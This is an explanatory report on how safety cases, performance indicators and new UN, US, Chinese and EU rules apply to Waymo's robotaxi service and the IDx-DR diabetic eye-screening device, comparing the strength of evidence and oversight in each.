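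### Noticing when a claim fails

A safety case that was convincing at release can become wrong when the software or the streets change. UL 4600 therefore calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim may be false. Wagner and Carlan, whose company helped write the standard, distinguish two types. Lagging indicators count harm or dangerous behaviour on the road, such as crashes and traffic violations. Leading indicators track problems that could later cause harm, for example by measuring how often the shuttle's lidar detects a person the camera missed.

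Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars illegally pass no more than one in 10,000 stopped school buses. If the claim is true and the fleet meets 500 a day, the company should expect at most one illegal pass in 20 school days, and the chance of four or more is at most about 2%. Before release, the company could commit to suspending service near schools if it counts four in that time. An agreed limit like this could have helped settle the dispute over whether Waymo should drive in Austin while students are traveling to and from school.

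Indicators are least informative at release, when a fleet has driven few miles, so they can't justify launching a product with weak evidence. They also miss anything nobody measures. For example, an indicator that compares camera and lidar detections won't record a pedestrian that both sensors fail to detect.

### Do safety cases reduce harm?

There is little evidence on whether these methods prevent harm. Habli and colleagues observe that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth their cost. Published applications of AMLAS show that engineers can use it in medicine, aviation and driving. Paterson and colleagues are running more case studies to test how practical it is, but neither these studies nor the published applications measure whether fewer people get hurt.

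A direct comparison would be difficult because companies that write careful safety cases probably also test their products carefully, so a lower crash rate could have either cause. Serious accidents are also so rare that it would take a long time to tell good methods from bad ones.

Researchers could get part of the answer sooner by planting known hazards in a design and giving it to several teams. Half the teams would write a safety case with defeaters, and the rest would spend the same time on ordinary testing and hazard analysis. If the first group found more of the hazards, companies would have a good reason to pay for the extra work.

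## Two safety cases worked through: a driverless taxi service and an eye-screening device

Waymo has published the outline of a safety case for its robotaxis. The FDA didn't require one from the maker of the eye-screening device IDx-DR, but the agency's record of its decision and the trial supporting that decision contain most of the material for the same kind of argument.

### Waymo's top claim

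Waymo claims that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults in vehicles, defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral values. Engineers can estimate how often a robotaxi will injure someone, but they can't determine from that estimate what injury rate is acceptable. The company therefore has to choose acceptance criteria and justify them.

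*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, sets out the argument and divides hazards into three layers. The examples in the table apply those layers to events in Waymo's record and to one invented fault.

| Layer | Where the hazard comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural | The vehicle's hardware and software components | A lidar stops working |
| Behavioural | The way the system drives | A car drives between cones into a closed freeway lane |
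| In-service operational | The way the company runs the service | Requests to remote staff pile up during a power cut |

Each layer needs its own evidence. For example, tests of a single car would not have revealed the backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut.

In a later paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò and colleagues describe twelve acceptance criteria for approving a new software release. They include cybersecurity, predicted collision risk, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, compliance with traffic rules, and how much the cars hold up other traffic. Separate criteria keep a good crash rate from hiding other failings. For instance, the fault behind the school-bus recall would count against a release under the traffic-rules criterion.

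The company predicts a release's risk before launch and then compares the prediction with what happens on the road. Favarò and colleagues also want reviewers to check whether the criteria together support the safety case's top claim and whether the evidence for each criterion is trustworthy.

For its collision-avoidance criterion, Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road. Scanlon and colleagues (2022), also at Waymo, tested both in simulations of real fatal crashes. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The model driver is a harder standard than the average driver, and the software's lead is much smaller than in Waymo's crash statistics. The test also starts after another road user has created the danger, so it can't measure how often Waymo's software would create one.

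The papers explain how Waymo reaches a decision, but they don't give the pass marks for each criterion or the results for any release. An outsider can judge whether the argument has a sensible structure but can't check its conclusion.

An independent auditor could see more. Waymo said in 2025 that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme. Such an audit can establish that a company has sound procedures for writing, reviewing and updating its case, but not that its cars recognise a flooded road. Waymo issued recalls over floods and closed freeway lanes in 2026.

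### What the UN rules demand

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also covers the United States, China and Canada. The two share a technical foundation and apply to systems at Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

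According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that both drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on driving tests with a pass mark.

| Requirement | What the manufacturer must do | What the authority or its assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manage risk throughout the system's life, including risks from suppliers | Audits the system |
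| Testing | Use simulation, test tracks and public roads, and show that the simulations are credible | Assesses the test environments and may run tests of its own |
| Safety case | Describe the system and argue from evidence that it poses no unreasonable risk | Reviews the case |
| Monitoring in service | Track performance and report serious events | Receives the reports |
| Data recording | Fit a recorder that stores safety-relevant data | Uses the data for oversight |

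Without the recorder, investigators depend on whatever the company chose to save. Under expert recommendations summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the recorder would log when the system switches on or off, leaves its operational design domain (ODD) or begins a fallback. It would also store the car's motion and sensor data from around the time of a collision.

The rules also cover how the car should drive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group for carmakers and their suppliers, quotes the main clauses of the January draft of the Global Technical Regulation in its comments to NHTSA. Under this draft, the system must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". It must drive without causing collisions and obey the traffic rules where it operates. After a collision, it must stay still unless a "road safety agent" directs it to move.

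That last clause would have forbidden the manoeuvre in which a Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. The trade group objects that in many parts of the United States it may take some time for anyone with authority to arrive, but a blocked road is still the lesser danger.

The rules distinguish two types of driving feature by their fallback. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company Autocrypt, explains that one type may ask a person in the car to take over, while the other never depends on one. The first type must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to what the rules call a "mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is a weaker claim than the industry's older term, "minimal", which Koopman had criticised.

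### When they take effect

Regulation No. 185 was not due to enter into force as soon as reports of the June vote suggested. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* incorrectly put entry into force about a month away for both sets of rules.

The United Nations (2026) formally notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the regulation on 30 July. They have six months to object. If no more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force when that period ends, about 30 January 2027. It won't apply in countries that have objected or given notice that they won't apply it from that date.

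The official guidance on interpreting the rules will probably arrive even later. The forum plans to consider adopting it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). For at least the first weeks, manufacturers and authorities may have to work from a draft when deciding how much evidence is enough.

Approval under the regulation won't automatically let a driverless car onto public roads. *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (electrive, 2026) explains that the rules give countries a common basis for issuing their own approvals.

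Countries that apply the regulation will recognise one another's approvals. When Switzerland asked whether the expertise requirements for authorities also applied to countries that only receive an approval, the United Kingdom answered that they applied only to the authority that grants it. One careless review could therefore allow a system with a weak safety case into many countries, where perhaps nobody has the expertise to notice the weakness.

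### What the US vote binds

The United States supported the rules, but it isn't a party to the 1958 agreement, so Regulation No. 185 doesn't apply there. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) describes the limited consequences of the vote on the Global Technical Regulation. Once the forum establishes such a regulation, each country in the 1998 agreement should start the process of writing some or all of it into national law. A country that finds it can't do so must explain why to the forum in writing.

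The vote therefore commits the US government to considering the rules. It creates no duties for Waymo, which can release software in the United States without showing NHTSA a safety case. To create such duties, NHTSA would have to propose a domestic rule and invite public comment. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the agency also lacks the legal authority to approve a driving system before its release.

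For now NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance, which companies would be free to ignore. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, roadworks and behaviour after a crash, so it could cover most of the failures robotaxis have become known for.

A US company that wants to sell driving systems in Europe or Japan will have a stronger reason to comply. China went further and published its own mandatory national standard on 30 July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

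### Who counts as a competent and careful driver

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the vote but objected to much of the draft. Its most important objection is that nobody can measure the performance of a competent and careful driver. NHTSA has acknowledged that the data and methods needed to support performance standards for driving systems "do not yet exist".

Waymo's safety advantage depends on which drivers its cars are compared with. The company reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers. If competent and careful drivers have half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's cars have 64% fewer than careful drivers. If careful drivers have a fifth as many as the average, the advantage shrinks to 10%, which is well within the uncertainty of the benchmark. If they have a tenth as many, Waymo's cars have more injury crashes per mile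 than careful drivers.

The trade group suggests relying on "absence of unreasonable risk" until researchers can define the benchmark better. But that standard is even harder to measure, because it includes no driver to compare the car with. With the careful-driver benchmark, reviewers can at least ask what a careful driver would have done in a particular situation, such as whether they would have driven at 17 mph past a school at drop-off time. Reviewers may still disagree about the answer, as they do about Waymo's collision in Santa Monica.

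The objection to the ban on causing collisions is stronger. Read literally, the ban would put a manufacturer in breach after a single collision that its system caused, even if its cars had driven a billion miles. The trade group points to blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the distance a car needs to stop. These don't excuse every crash, but they mean no manufacturer could honestly promise that its system will never cause one. The clause makes more sense as a design aim, which engineers could use to rule out planned behaviour that depends on other people getting out of the way.

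The trade group also doubts that any country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft expects. This is an odd reason to leave the judgment to manufacturers, but it is a serious warning that approvals in the first few years may not reflect a thorough assessment. The draft requires an independent review of each case but doesn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The trade group wants to allow internal reviewers, arguing that outsiders would have trouble getting confidential information and wouldn't necessarily do a better job.

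A frank safety case could also be used against the company that wrote it. US courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, and a list of reasons to doubt a car's safety would help anyone suing over a crash. If lawyers advise engineers to leave their doubts out, the case loses the part most useful to a reviewer. The trade group wants legal protection for internal safety analyses, which could encourage candour but would also make it harder for injured people to find out what a company knew.

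Governments have also found gaps. In a September 2026 paper, Britain identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessing them. In October, Britain suggested that new requirements might be needed for cars that don't get expected remote support, as happened in San Francisco. Japan has asked for work on end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce after an accident.

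An organisation called Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The draft already described animal behaviour in an annex, and some experts asked whether adding animals to the definition would require a car to respond to insects. The experts put off the decision.

The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. The warning seems right, since an authority can check a manufacturer's reasoning only as well as the evidence allows.

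### Building the case for IDx-DR

The top claim for IDx-DR would be that its benefits outweigh its risks when primary care clinics use it on adults who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The FDA made a similar judgment in 2018. The top claim holds only if five smaller claims are true.

| Claim | Support | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics test only eligible patients | Label and staff training | Staff overlook a pregnancy or an earlier diagnosis |
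| The device reports only on usable images | Automatic quality check | A clear image misses a lesion at the edge of the retina |
| It finds enough of the disease | 173 of 198 cases in the trial | The disease looks different in another population |
| Patients with a positive report, or with no report, see a specialist | Instructions to the clinic | The patient can't get or afford an appointment |
| Patients with a negative report return in 12 months | Recommendation on the report | The patient takes the result as a lasting all-clear |

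The trial strongly supports the claim about finding disease. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues recruited 900 people at ten primary care sites, where clinic staff operated the device. This is better evidence than a test on stored photographs from a specialist hospital, because the results include the mistakes ordinary operators make. The researchers excluded people with persistent vision problems, certain serious retinal diseases, or earlier laser treatment or surgery on the retina. Most of these people also fall outside the device's scope, so the trial population matches the patients the claim covers.

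The researchers set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Measured sensitivity was 87.4%, but with only 198 cases the 95% interval runs from about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be below the target. A safety case would have to explain why the target was 85%, because whether a shortfall matters depends on that reason.

Those figures also leave out the 33 people whose images never passed the quality check, 10 of whom had more than mild retinopathy. Their effect on the device's record depends on the clinic.

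| What the clinic does with patients who get no report | Cases referred | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refers none of them | 173 of 208 | 83% |
| Refers all of them, as the instructions require | 183 of 208 | 88% |

Referring everyone without a usable image also sends 23 people without the disease to a specialist, which lowers specificity from 89.5% to about 86%. That is a small drawback compared with the benefit of finding ten more cases. But the quality check is a guardrail only if the clinic acts on it, because a person has to make the appointment when the software withholds a report.

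### How ISO 14971 does part of the work

Medical device makers organise this kind of reasoning with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing a device's risks. The maker first decides what level of risk it will accept. It then identifies hazards in normal use and foreseeable misuse, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reduces the risks it considers too high. The standard gives priority to safer design, then protective measures, then warnings and training. The maker then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits, and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale.

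For IDx-DR, the lesion detectors and the operating threshold are part of the design, the quality check is a protective measure, and the warning about pregnant patients is safety information. These are ordered by how much they depend on people, starting with the least. A clinic can ignore the warning, but it can't make the device report on a photograph that fails the quality check.

The FDA's record is similar. It lists three risks to health: false positives that lead to unnecessary procedures, false negatives that delay treatment, and operators who fail to supply good enough images. To address these risks, the FDA requires clinical performance data, software testing based on a hazard analysis, staff training, tests of whether the training works, and warnings on the label. It also requires a protocol that specifies which technical changes could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

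Together these documents cover much of what a safety case would, linking hazards to controls and controls to evidence. They tend not to spell out the reasoning that connects these parts, especially the assumptions about what happens outside the device.

The standard allows a maker to split the probability of harm into two factors: the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then leads to harm. For a missed case of retinopathy, the second factor depends on when somebody next examines the patient. Suppose 5% of patients with a missed case lose vision if they return after a year, and 30% do if they stay away for several years. If 70% return after a year, the average chance of harm is 12.5%. If only half do, it rises to 17.5%, a 40% increase in risk without any change in the device.

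A safety case would record the return rate as an assumption, with someone responsible for checking it. A risk file can include it too, but the usual table of hazards and controls doesn't draw attention to it, so an assessor could approve every row without asking how many patients come back.

The device's safety case also depends on an implicit comparison with the care patients would otherwise get. When it announced its decision, the FDA said that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. A device that finds 87% of cases is a large improvement for a patient who would otherwise get no examination, but it could be worse than seeing a specialist.

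If 123 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and half of the 1,000 see a specialist who finds every case, the specialist will find about 62 cases. If the clinic screens everyone with IDx-DR instead, the device will flag about 107 cases, but those patients still need to see a specialist for treatment. Screening gets more people with the disease to a specialist only if more than about 57% of those 107 go. That threshold would be lower if the specialist sometimes missed the disease. The favourable benefit-risk decision depends partly on a follow-up rate that the FDA's record doesn't set and the trial didn't measure.

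### What later studies found

Wolf and colleagues measured both attendance and follow-up in the ACCESS trial (2024). They randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to get either an IDx-DR examination during a visit to their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist with some education about why the eye examination mattered. Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the second.

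This is good evidence that a device in the clinic reaches people whom referrals don't. The follow-up was less impressive. In the device group, 64% of patients with an abnormal result saw a specialist. That is only slightly above the 57% in the calculation, and the trial gave these patients more attention than a busy clinic might.

The participants were 8 to 21 years old, below the age for which the FDA authorised the device, so their results may not carry over to adults. An earlier study by the same group tested the device's accuracy in 310 young people and found a sensitivity of 85.7%, but so few of them had disease that the 95% confidence interval ran from 42% to nearly 100%. A clinic that used the device on children would have evidence about attendance but very little about how often the device misses disease.

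Van der Heijden and colleagues (2018) tested a European version of the device in a Dutch diabetes programme. Only 898 of 1,415 people (63%) had photographs that passed both the experts' and the device's quality checks, compared with 96% in the American trial. The programme had taken the photographs for its own screening, without immediate feedback from the device. This suggests that the quality check works well largely because the operator can retake a poor photograph while the patient is still in the chair.

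Their results also depend on how disease is defined. With the same software and photographs, the device found 91% of the 22 people who needed a referral under one grading scheme, and 68% of the 73 who needed one under another. A safety case has to state which definition its claim uses and explain why that definition picks out the patients who need treatment. IDx-DR's intended use meets the first requirement by specifying an ETDRS level, but clinics that follow another scheme can't assume the 87% applies to them.

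### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats the two products very differently, although it classes AI in both as high-risk if existing product law requires an outside assessment.

For medical devices, the Act adds to the requirements of device law. Most diagnostic software needs a certificate from a notified body, so it falls into the high-risk class. Its maker must manage risks, justify the training data, keep logs, and design the product so that people can oversee it. The notified body can check compliance with these duties when it assesses the device. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

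The Act's requirement for human oversight will be awkward for a device like IDx-DR, which is valuable because it works without a specialist. The Act scales oversight to the risk and the product's autonomy, so it may not require a person to check every image. A maker could argue that clinic staff can refuse to use the device and that specialists examine everyone with a positive report, but neither safeguard helps a patient who gets a false negative. Regularly checking a sample of negative reports would be more convincing oversight.

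Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to vehicles. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under vehicle law, which manufacturers then follow. The EU's existing type-approval rules for driving systems require a safety management system, set parameters for traffic scenarios, and specify what data manufacturers must report from cars in use, according to EUR-Lex. A robotaxi maker therefore deals with one approval system, while a device maker has to satisfy two laws. In December 2025, the Commission proposed ending this difference by treating medical devices like vehicles.

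### The two arguments compared

| | Waymo's robotaxi service | IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The driving system poses no unreasonable risk | The benefits of screening outweigh its risks |
| Scope | Mapped areas of certain cities, within limits on roads and weather | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, photographed with one type of camera |
| Comparator | Human drivers in the same areas; for some tests, a model of an attentive driver | Expert grading for accuracy; often no examination at all for benefit |
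| Main hazards | Collisions, illegal or dangerous manoeuvres, blocked streets | Missed disease, needless referrals, patients who get no usable result |
| Fallback | Stop, pull over or ask remote staff | Give no report and refer the patient |
| Evidence | Simulation, scenario tests and 271 million driverless miles | One trial with 819 analysed participants, and smaller studies since |
| Monitoring | Vehicle data, crash reports, citations and outside complaints | Complaints and reports of serious harm; no routine check of negative results |
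| Who judges | Waymo for each release; state permits and federal recalls | The FDA, before the device went on sale |

The safety case for the eye-screening device is easier to check than Waymo's. One trial tested a locked version of the whole product on the people it was meant for, against a target set in advance, and an agency outside the company judged the result. Waymo has far more data, but its software kept changing while the cars collected it, and the company itself decides whether a release is ready. Under Regulation No. 185, an authority would review the safety case for a driving system before approval, which would make oversight in the two fields more alike.

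Monitoring can detect errors more easily in the driverless taxi service than in the eye-screening device. A car that enters a closed lane leaves a recording and often witnesses, so Waymo could find faults that its tests had missed, whereas a false negative screening report looks the same as a correct one.

The weakest claim in Waymo's case is that its pre-release review will catch dangerous behaviour in uncommon situations. The review missed faults in how the cars handled school buses, floods and closed freeway lanes, and these faults then appeared on public roads. An assessor should ask Waymo to list comparable situations its cars haven't yet met on the road, give the test results for each, and say which results would make it withhold a release.

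The least supported claim about IDx-DR is that it still finds as much disease in everyday clinics as it did in the trial. The trial took place before 2018 at ten sites, and no routine process compares the device's negative reports with an expert's reading. Follow-up after a positive report is also uncertain, but clinics can count the appointments. Counting missed cases would require paying specialists to regrade photographs the device passed as healthy, and neither the clinic nor the maker has much reason to do so unless a regulator asks.
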